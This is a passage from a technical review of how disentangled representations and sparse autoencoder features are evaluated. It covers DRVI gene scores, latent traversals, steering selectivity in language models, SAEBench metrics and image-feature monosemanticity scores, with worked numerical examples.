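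Perceptual distance measures how much an image changed, but not what changed. A classifier for attributes such as smiling or hair colour could fill in the matrix of effects instead, but its errors would affect the score. If a brightness classifier measured b + 0.3s instead of b, encoder A's size feature would seem to change brightness by 0.3 per step, and the feature's concentration would fall from 1 to 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77, even though it changes only size.

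Another test needs neither attributes nor a perceptual distance. In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020) test whether one can tell from a pair of images which feature changed between them. They report that the results agree well with label-based scores. Encoder B would pass, though, because u moves size and brightness in the same direction and v moves them in opposite directions. The test thus requires features to have recognisably different effects, but it doesn't require each feature to affect only one attribute.

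### Gene expression and the DRVI tool

In *Unsupervised Deep Disentangled Representation of Single-Cell Omics with DRVI* (2025), Moinfar and Theis present a VAE for data on gene activity in individual cells. Its decoder processes each feature separately, then adds up the features' contributions to each gene's expression. This lets users measure each feature's contribution directly, according to the *DRVI* page in the documentation of scvi-tools, the software library where the model is now maintained.

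DRVI's original traversal code moves each feature from the lowest to the highest value observed in the data, with ten steps on each side of zero. It starts from 100 base points, which are random codes near zero rather than real cells, and compares the decoded expression at each step with that of the same base point without the traversal. It keeps increases and decreases of a feature separate because the two directions may affect different genes, and a single variance would merge them.

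Even if a feature always adds the same amount to a gene's expression, its effect varies when measured as a ratio, which is how biologists usually compare expression. Adding 8 units multiplies expression by nine from a base of 1 but raises it by only about 9% from a base of 90. DRVI therefore computes two scores for every gene. The first is the logarithm of the ratio at the base points, after adding 0.1 to both values to avoid dividing by zero. The second adds to both values the most that the other features could contribute.

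For a gene that rises from 1 to 9, the first score is log(9.1/1.1) ≈ 2.11. If other features could contribute up to 90 units, the second is log(99.1/91.1) ≈ 0.08. If they could contribute only 1 unit, it is log(10.1/2.1) ≈ 1.57. The combined score multiplies the two, which gives about 0.18 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The combined score is zero for genes whose first score is below 1 or whose scores are small relative to other features' scores. A high combined score requires both a large effect and a gene that other features don't affect much. A feature can score highly on hundreds of genes, so the combined score measures a different kind of concentration from the one defined earlier.

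*Disentangled representation learning with DRVI*, an scvi-tools tutorial on 32,484 immune cells, reports a combined score of only 0.0015 for the gene TCL1A when the first feature decreases. A second score, which averages a feature's effect over the observed cells, is 2.50 for the same gene and feature. For decreases in the fourth feature, the two scores are 1.26 and 7.24. The large gap for the first feature arises mostly because the combined score requires effects to be specific to a feature, while the averages over observed cells include genes that many features affect. The gap therefore does not show that the traversal was unrealistic.

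*A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood* used DRVI's gene scores to filter its model's features. The model had 256 features, of which 147 exceeded an absolute value of 1 in at least one cell. The researchers kept the 133 that had at least one gene with a score of 0.5 or more, then tested which of them changed when cells were exposed to different signalling proteins. The filter selects features that strongly affect at least one gene, and the later tests on real cells provide the evidence that these features matter biologically.

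### Decoding codes that never occur

The values in a traversal may each be normal for their feature but together form a combination that was absent from the decoder's training data. Suppose size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9 across the discs. A size of 2 is fairly common, and so is a brightness of 0. But among discs with a brightness of 0, only 19% of the variance in size remains, so a size of 2 is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean. The image the decoder produces for that combination depends on how it extrapolates, not on examples in the data.

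Long ranges cause the same problem with a single feature. Under a standard normal prior, a value above 5 or below -5 occurs about once in 1.7 million draws, yet Lang and colleagues moved features by 5 from their encoded means on three of their datasets. DRVI limits the range to observed values, which prevents extreme values of one feature but not unusual combinations of features.

Researchers can partly check a traversal by encoding the decoded output again. If the traversed feature is not close to the value it was set to, or the other features have changed, the encoder and decoder are inconsistent in that region. Consistency is weaker evidence, since both networks may extrapolate in the same way. Researchers can also compare the average effect over the full range with the effect of small steps around real inputs. If a feature has a clean effect only far from the data, the traversal provides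 little evidence of how the model represents real examples.

Extrapolation is sometimes intentional. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on images in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. It then started traversals from an image with a combination of factors absent from the training data, to test whether the model could generalise.

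### Choosing which traversals to show

The paper states that those traversals came from the model with the highest DCI score among 180, so readers know they are seeing the best case. Many figures lack this information, and a few well-chosen rows can make an inconsistent feature look consistent.

Suppose changing a feature has an unwanted side effect on 30% of base inputs. A figure with five randomly chosen inputs has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of showing no side effect. If a researcher makes ten such figures and publishes the cleanest, the chance that it shows none is about 84%. Choosing the cleanest result across features, training runs or traversal ranges can hide side effects in the same way.

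Side effects can be easy to see once someone points them out. In *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, changing a thickness feature in the unconstrained model also changed the type of item in some images, which the paper highlighted. A reader who saw only the other images would have had no reason to suspect this.

It is fairer to choose the base inputs at random before decoding anything, and to show the inputs with the least typical effects beside those with typical effects. Detecting rare side effects takes many more inputs than a figure can show. A researcher needs about 300 base inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs on 1% of inputs, which is practical only if a program measures the changes.

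## Language-model features that score well but steer several concepts

Traversing a VAE's features tests only the VAE's own decoder, so researchers test what SAE features do by steering the language model itself. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored SAE features against known concepts and then steered them to test whether a high disentanglement score predicts an effect on only one concept.

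### Sentences with four known concepts

The researchers generated sentences with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences through random choices. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The training set had about 382,000 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

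Because the grammar sets the labels, the researchers could make two of them correlate. In the main experiments, a hidden common cause made science sentences more likely to be positive, and the researchers varied the correlation from 0 to 1. They did this only in the data for training the SAEs and probes. The language models stayed fixed, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations. A feature that mixed science with positive sentiment would therefore score worse in testing.

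The language models were Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on each:

- ReLU SAEs, the basic form.
- TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations.
- SpADE SAEs, which assume less about how concepts are arranged in activation space.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

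The first three used activations from the middle layer, and the SSAEs used the last layer. For comparison, the study included public SAEs trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained on the concept labels.

### High scores, but split concepts

Each linear probe on the middle layer identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others. A linear method can therefore separate the concepts in these activations.

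No SAE matched the probes on MCC. Each concept was matched to its most correlated feature on the training sentences, and the correlation was then measured on the test sentences, which prevents chance matches from raising the score. Most methods got worse once the correlation between the two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. The SSAEs held up until that correlation reached 1, when the two concepts no longer differed in any sentence.

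All the SAEs scored high on the DCI measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Simple probes could recover every concept from the features, and most features mattered for only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, which is called feature splitting. The high disentanglement scores call for some caution because an SAE has far more features than there were concepts, and extra features can raise the score even when they mix concepts.

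To measure the splitting, the researchers trained probes that could use only k features. For most SAEs, accuracy began to level off at around 10 features. For the ReLU SAEs, it was still rising at 50, but these were hardly sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, about half of their features were active at a time, compared with 0.6% for the TopK SAEs.

Mueller and colleagues used these scores to predict how steering would fail. If a concept is split over ten features, changing one of them might not be enough to steer it. But if each feature represents a single concept, changing it should not affect other concepts.

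### Steering one concept at a time

The steering test treats each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", separately:

1. Find the feature whose activation correlates most with the value.
2. Encode the model's activations and set that feature to α times its highest activation in the training data. The main results use α = 5.
3. Decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors don't count as effects of steering.
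4. Run the remaining layers and use probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept value.

The probes report log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability they give to a value. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the researcher steers the feature for value i. The two scores are

steering selectivity = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

concept independence = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|.

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target value with the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature on that value with the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on it. For "news", both sums leave out all four domains, because making a text more like news has to make it less like another domain.

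Suppose steering the science feature changes the log-odds of science by 2, positive sentiment by 1 and passive voice by 3. Its selectivity is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. If steering the positive-sentiment and passive-voice features each changes the log-odds of science by 0.5, the independence of science is 2/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2.

The table gives mean scores, with the best single score in brackets. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

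| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
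| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the target concepts in the intended direction but also moved many unrelated ones, the opposite of the predicted failure. All the means are below 1, so a typical feature changed the other concepts more in total than it changed its target.

Correlated training data do not explain this, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased six of the twelve means and lowered the other six.

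### Additive effects can still spread

The features might affect several concepts because they interact inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features in the same run and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call two features disjoint if

effect of i and j together = effect of i alone + effect of j alone.

They used five values of α from 0.1 to 5 and measured the effects on science and on positive sentiment. The sums predicted the joint effects with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE.

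Encoder B's features pass this test but are still unselective. Raising either u or v alone changes both the size and the brightness of a disc. Raising both by 1 makes the disc larger by 1.41 and leaves its brightness unchanged, exactly as their separate effects predict. Additivity requires only that neither feature alters the other's effect, so each can still affect any number of concepts.

A feature can track one factor perfectly and still change two when steered. In the code with features s and u, the decoder computes brightness as √2u − s. Feature s equals the disc's size and has no correlation with brightness, so a search by correlation would choose it for size. But raising s by 1 while u stays fixed makes the disc larger by 1 and dimmer by 1. On real discs, u changes along with s and compensates for this dimming, but steering s alone removes that compensation. The same could happen in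 an SAE that splits a concept over ten features if someone sets one of them to five times its usual maximum and leaves the other nine unchanged.

The paper also describes disjoint features as acting on subspaces that do not overlap, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Two identical features in a linear decoder would pass the test, because steering both has twice the effect of steering one. For the SSAEs, additivity may simply follow from the setup. Their features and the probes are both at the final layer, so the effects must add if nothing nonlinear lies between them.

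Because effects add in encoder B, changing u and v together can alter the size alone. A researcher who had measured how each feature of a language model affects each concept could look for a similar combination that changes one concept and cancels the side effects. This would work only if the effects stayed much the same from one text to another.

### Other influences on the ratios

The denominators leave out the target, so the ratios have no upper limit. A perfectly selective feature, such as encoder A's size feature, would get 1/0. Including the target in the denominator would turn a ratio r into a share, r/(1 + r), which is at most 1. On that scale a selectivity of 0.25 becomes 0.2, and 0.84 becomes 0.46.

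Because the ratio has no upper limit, one high score can also raise the mean considerably. The SSAE trained on Gemma-2-2B at a correlation of 0.1 has a mean independence of 0.50 and a best score of 1.67. If the mean covers all 11 concept values, the other ten average 0.38.

The number of concepts affects the score even more. Encoder B's feature u changes size and brightness equally, yet its selectivity is 0.71/0.71 = 1, higher than any mean in the table, because it has only one other factor to affect. If a feature moves its target by 1 and every other value by 0.1, its selectivity is 1.43 with seven other values and 0.14 with 70. Selectivity scores therefore can't be compared between studies that use different lists of concepts.

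The scores in the table look less bad when we consider that the denominator sums the effects on several values. If all 11 values count, the sum covers seven values for a domain feature and nine for a voice feature. A feature with a selectivity of 0.25 then moves each of the other values about half as far as its target, on average. A feature with a selectivity of 0.84 moves them about 15% as far, which might be acceptable for some uses. Side effects on voice and tense also count twice, because a shift towards the passive is an equal shift away from the active.

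The probes are another source of doubt. Mueller and colleagues found that the final-layer probes were accurate for their own concepts and at chance for the others, and concluded that the spread was more likely due to the features than to the probes. But they tested the probes on ordinary sentences, and steering at five times the maximum can push activations far outside the probes' training range. Suppose a third property c is 0 for every disc in the training data. A probe that computes b + 0.3c gives the exact brightness of those discs. If steering then sets c to 5, the probe's output rises by 1.5 even though the brightness has not changed.

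Some of the spread may also be correct behaviour. Scientific prose uses the passive more than most writing. A model that has learned this should produce more passives when someone steers it towards science, even if the feature represents only science.

Repeating the test at lower strengths, or steering along a random direction or a probe's direction, would help separate these explanations. The selectivity table covers only SAEs at one strength, so it can't show how much of the spread comes from SAEs in particular. By the paper's own account, its sentences are much narrower than ordinary text, and it tested only four concepts, all categorical. It also notes that placing the SSAEs on a different layer complicates comparisons between architectures.

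The effects are visible in generated text. After the opening "Once upon a time", steering Gemma-2-2B towards science produced a story about a girl with a congenital heart defect. When the SAE was trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, steering towards science also made the girl brave.

### Features that detect a concept and features that control it

The steering test selects features by what they respond to. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that this is a poor way to find features that change a model's output. Its method starts by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions of tokens (words or parts of words), a technique called the logit lens. The 20 tokens with the highest values are those the feature would promote if it acted directly on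 the output.

They then compute two scores for each feature. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increase the feature. They take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered model. In a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a token with a noticeable probability always ranks near the top, so the first factor is close to 1 and the score is nearly equal to the token's probability.

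Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both.

A feature from layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although too much steering made the model repeat "hair".

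Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. This rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, the test counts the same tokens that the output score uses, so the two measures partly overlap.

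AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test because it also rates whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is measured against the lower ratings that AxBench had published for SAEs, not against these unfiltered results. Prompting the model still scored much higher, at about 1.07. The filter also appears to drop every concept whose feature fails it. If so, the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the averages for other methods.

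Neither test measures side effects on other concepts, but Mueller and colleagues provide some evidence about them. They repeated their steering test with features chosen by their estimated contribution to the final-layer probe's output. The estimate multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the probe's output with respect to that activation. The chosen features moved their targets much further than before, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

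Steering several features at once doesn't reliably solve split concepts either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features with several existing methods and steered the top k together. Success didn't rise consistently with k for any of the methods. Past a certain point, the added features had little effect or worked against the target.

### Related experiments in 2026

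No one appears to have published a direct replication of the selectivity test. In the closest follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They took SAEs with about 65,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and removed one active feature at a time. For each context, they compared the model's next-token scores with and without the feature, using the SAE's reconstruction both times so that its errors cancelled. They then checked whether the changes for each feature pointed in a common direction across contexts.

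The features rarely had effects confined to one direction. Those associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Those associated with operations on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier, mostly had effects scattered in many directions.

We should expect a copying feature to have scattered effects, because removing it lowers the score of a different word in every prompt. Whether the effect looks consistent depends on which output we measure, as with the rectangle's width. There is also little evidence on these features, since the copying task yielded only four or five per SAE, while the factual task yielded between 2,828 and 12,900.

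The results for factual features are harder to explain away. They suggest that Arad and colleagues' output score, which relies on a single neutral prompt, may not hold for other prompts. They also make it less likely that one fixed combination of features could cancel side effects in every context. This is consistent with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, because the effects of two features can add exactly in every context even if each effect changes between contexts.

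*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the spread. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.74, like the pair Zhang and Wang found for "the" and "whose", adding 10 units of one also adds 7.4 units along the other. Steering a feature with many close neighbours therefore also pushes the activation in their directions.

To test this, Khan and colleagues measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more of a set of safety-related prompts. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, features whose 50 nearest neighbours were closer needed less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.546. The correlation was −0.288 in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and disappeared in a later layer of the same model. They suggest that close neighbours help when they also promote refusal. Steering would also push neighbours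 that represent something else, causing side effects, but the study measured only the effects on refusal.

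## Sparse autoencoder scores against practical tests

Besides steering, researchers want to use features to find where a language model represents a concept, remove a bias from a classifier, or change one fact without changing related ones. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test SAEs on such tasks, because developers of new SAEs mostly compared them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

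The measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered. Let H be the language model's loss when it predicts the next token normally, H* its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace them. The score is (H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H). If H is 2.5, H* is 2.7 and H₀ is 12.5, the SAE recovers 9.8/10 = 98% of the loss. But an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly and still explain nothing, by giving every possible input its own feature and activating one feature at a time.

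### Finding a concept, and the gaps in a feature

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. Karvonen and colleagues average each feature's activation over a text, pick the k features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on those features alone. They use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, and focus on k = 1. Every SAE did significantly better than single coordinates of the model's own activations, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. However, the SAEs' scores were close together, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

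A feature can also detect a concept well but systematically miss some cases. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each would have two active features on a text about pigs. In feature absorption, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by letting the pig feature carry the mammal direction as well, and the other feature then responds to mammals except pigs. A person who looked at the second feature's strongest examples would call it a mammal feature and would not notice that it misses pigs.

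The absorption test uses the first letters of words, because anyone can check them for every token:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. The probe's direction serves as the true direction for that letter.
2. Find the letter's main SAE features by sparse probing. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption.
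3. For tokens that the probe classifies correctly, check whether the main features supply less of the letter's direction than the model's activations contain. If so, compute the share of the SAE's total contribution that comes from other features.

Suppose the activations for the word "short" have a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction. The main S feature contributes 2 and a feature for the word "short" contributes 7. The absorption score for this token is 7/(2 + 7) ≈ 0.78. Karvonen and colleagues average over tokens and subtract the result from 1, so higher values are better.

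The benchmark's settings let any other feature with a positive contribution count as absorbing, however small its overlap with the letter's direction. If the main feature contributed 7 and 20 unrelated features contributed 0.1 each, the score would be 2/(7 + 2) ≈ 0.22. Part of the score may therefore reflect ordinary overlap between decoder directions.

Dead features, which never activate, can also distort absorption scores. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. After improving the training procedure, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier ReLU SAEs did well because many of their features were dead.

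### Removing a concept

Steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many other features. Removing the concept is harder, because any feature left in place may still encode it. Two of the SAEBench tests therefore set features to zero, usually 20 at a time.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can use either gender or profession. They then train a separate probe for gender, find the SAE features that most influence this probe, and set them to zero. Finally, they test the original classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

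(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased),

where A_biased and A_ablated are its accuracies at identifying the profession before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 80% and 95%, the score is 20/35 ≈ 0.57.

The two encoders for size and brightness score differently on this test. Suppose a classifier is trained on discs that are either large and bright or small and dim, and learns to use s + b. On discs whose size and brightness are independent, the sign of s + b gives the right size class 75% of the time. With encoder A, setting the brightness feature to zero leaves only s, so accuracy rises to 100% and the score is 1. With encoder B, s + b equals √2u, so removing u reduces accuracy to 50%, for a score of −1. Removing v has no effect, for a score of 0, so no choice of features in B removes the bias.

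Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. For each class, the researchers remove its most relevant features and measure the accuracy of every class's probe. The score is the average loss of accuracy for the targeted class minus the average loss for the others. If removing the dentist features costs the dentist probe 25 percentage points and the other probes 2 points on average, the result is 0.23. (The paper prints the formula with the sign reversed, which would make good SAEs score below zero.)

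SCR and TPP measure only what probes can detect in the SAE's output. They take little compute because they don't run the language model on the altered activations, but a feature that affects a probe may not affect the model. The unlearning test runs the model with features associated with dangerous biology set to negative values whenever they activate. It measures how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%. Gemma-2-2B scored well enough for this test on only one of the available question sets, so its evidence is narrow.

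### Matryoshka SAEs and the change in rankings

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input using only that group's features. The smallest group must reconstruct the input with few features, which favours general ones, and the larger groups add detail.

Nesting discourages absorption. In the earlier example, a text about algebra has a component of 3 along a general direction for mathematics and 4 along a direction specific to algebra. If the smallest group contains only the general feature, the group's squared error on this text is 16 when that feature is active. If the feature switches off because a feature in a later group has absorbed the general direction, the error rises to 25. In an ordinary SAE, the same absorption could leave the error unchanged.

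Karvonen and colleagues ranked SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 65,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active on each token, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL with 40 to 200 active features, and were at or near the top on sparse probing.

ReLU SAEs also ranked differently depending on the measure. They had the worst reconstructions and the most absorption, but the versions with more than 200 active features gave the best results on probing with a single feature.

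As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most other designs. The researchers suspect that feature splitting and absorption caused the decline in SCR. Removing 20 features takes away a smaller share of a larger SAE, but that doesn't seem to explain the decline, because SCR still fell for most of the designs when the researchers varied the number removed.

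The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared above 200 active features, and they did not lead on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the tests. SAEs with more than 400 active features did better on TPP and RAVEL, but sparser ones often had higher interpretability scores, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. They also advise against merging the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

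### RAVEL's two halves

In the *RAVEL* test, the experimenter tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, by copying feature values from a second entity, such as Tokyo. Unlike the values in many steering experiments, each copied value has occurred on a real input, but the resulting combination of features may be new.

Cause is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes to the second entity's value. Isolation is the share on which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the mean of the two.

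Suppose the target is the country, and the other attributes are language and continent. The model gives the new country on 80% of prompts, so Cause is 0.8. It keeps the original language on 90% and the original continent on 50%, so Isolation is 0.7. The score is the average of Cause and Isolation, 0.75.

A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because an intervention that does nothing scores 0.5, with a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1. Copying everything from the second entity also scores about 0.5, with a Cause near 1 and an Isolation near 0. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained as an upper reference reached 0.87, so 0.75 is about two-thirds of the way from a useless intervention to the supervised one.

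Some attributes also depend on each other. A model that now places Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia, but this correct inference lowers the Isolation score. *RAVEL* acknowledges that country entails continent, and that there may be no feature for which both halves of the score equal 1.

*RAVEL* selects the features with large weights in a linear classifier for the attribute, while Karvonen and colleagues train a mask on 7,000 examples to select the features that give the best Cause and Isolation together. Their score measures how well a carefully chosen set of features can work, so a high value does not mean that any single feature corresponds to an attribute.

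### Similarity among the inputs that activate a feature

Tests with labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's features. Monosemanticity scores that don't need labels can cover all of them by measuring whether the inputs that activate a feature resemble each other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) define such a score for images. They rescale a feature's activations to run from 0 to 1. A separate image model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the images are. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's activations on the two images.

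For example, a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots, 0.2 on one of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler. The weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.016)/1.16 ≈ 0.65. If the ruler's activation were also 1, the score would fall to 0.35. (The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the values it reports fit the weighted average.)

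Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images with text, and scored the features using the image model DINOv2. In CLIP's last layer, the raw neurons had an average score of 0.01, while the features of a Matryoshka SAE with four times as many coordinates averaged 0.23. In 79% of comparisons, people picked the higher-scoring set of images as the more focused one.

The raw neurons' scores depend almost entirely on the judge. With a smaller version of CLIP as the judge, the same neurons averaged 0.48, and the SAE features' average rose from 0.23 to 0.62. The average raw neuron judged by CLIP therefore scored about twice as high as the average SAE feature judged by DINOv2. This happens because DINOv2 gives unrelated photographs a similarity close to 0, while CLIP gives them nearly 0.5. We can correct for this by subtracting the raw neurons' average from the SAE features'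 average and dividing by the largest possible improvement. The SAE features then have much closer scores, about 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP.

The raw neurons are also a weak comparison. A neuron that is active to some degree on every image gives every pair of images substantial weight, so its score is close to the dataset's average similarity, regardless of what its most strongly activating images show. This probably explains why the raw neurons' scores hardly varied. By contrast, a feature that activates on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. The best features in the largest SAEs scored 1.00, but the average score in those SAEs was no higher than in smaller ones.

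The choice of judge affects feature scores as well as the baseline. If the judge's embeddings group photographs mainly by object, a feature that responds consistently to a blue background will get a low score. A judge that resembles the model under study may also make the same mistakes about which images belong together.

### Coherence among the features themselves

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compare images using the SAE's own features instead of an external judge. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average over the training data. To score a feature, they take pairs of images that both activate it and divide the number of features active on both images by the number active on at least one. The score is the average of this ratio over up to 1,000 pairs.

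If one image activates features for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates those for wings, beaks and sky, they share two of the four features and the ratio is 0.5. The reasoning is that a feature for one concept tends to occur in similar contexts. This holds for wings, but a feature for the colour red could be consistent and still score low, because red things appear in many different scenes. Duplicate features raise the score, because images that share one copy also share the others.

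The score also tends to be higher for sparser SAEs. If each image has K active features and two images share only the one being scored, the ratio is 1/(2K − 1). This is 0.05 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64, even though the images are equally unrelated in both cases.

Filus and Pokuciński tested both monosemanticity scores with a concept-deletion experiment. They trained 18 SAEs on each of the image models DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 classes of photographs. They then set the N most important features for a class to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows the correlation, across the 18 SAEs, between each average score and this drop in accuracy.

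| Features removed | DINOv3: coherence | DINOv3: similarity | CLIP: coherence | CLIP: similarity | BLIP2: coherence | BLIP2: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Coherence predicted the loss better than similarity did for CLIP, which fits the argument for not using a judge. Each model served as the judge for its own SAEs, and pairs of unrelated photographs have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP's embeddings, 0.33 in BLIP2's and 0.07 in DINOv3's. But similarity predicted the loss better for BLIP2 when the researchers removed up to eight features, and for DINOv3 throughout.

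Differences in sparsity among the 18 SAEs may have produced some of these correlations. Sparser SAEs often lost more accuracy when one or two features were removed, and they have higher coherence partly for the arithmetical reason above. Comparing SAEs with the same K would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also measured accuracy loss only on the target class. Removing a feature that supports ten classes would cause a large loss on each, so the result shows that class information is concentrated in a few features, but not that each feature serves only one class.

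### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained an SAE with about 16,000 features for every combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity.

For interpretability, they used SAEBench's automated score, which relies on a language model's descriptions of the features, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments. For steering, they used AxBench, in which a language model separately rates the concept, the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. They tried six steering strengths on 100 features per SAE, using five instructions to choose the strength and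 five others to score the result.

They then compared every pair of SAEs using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

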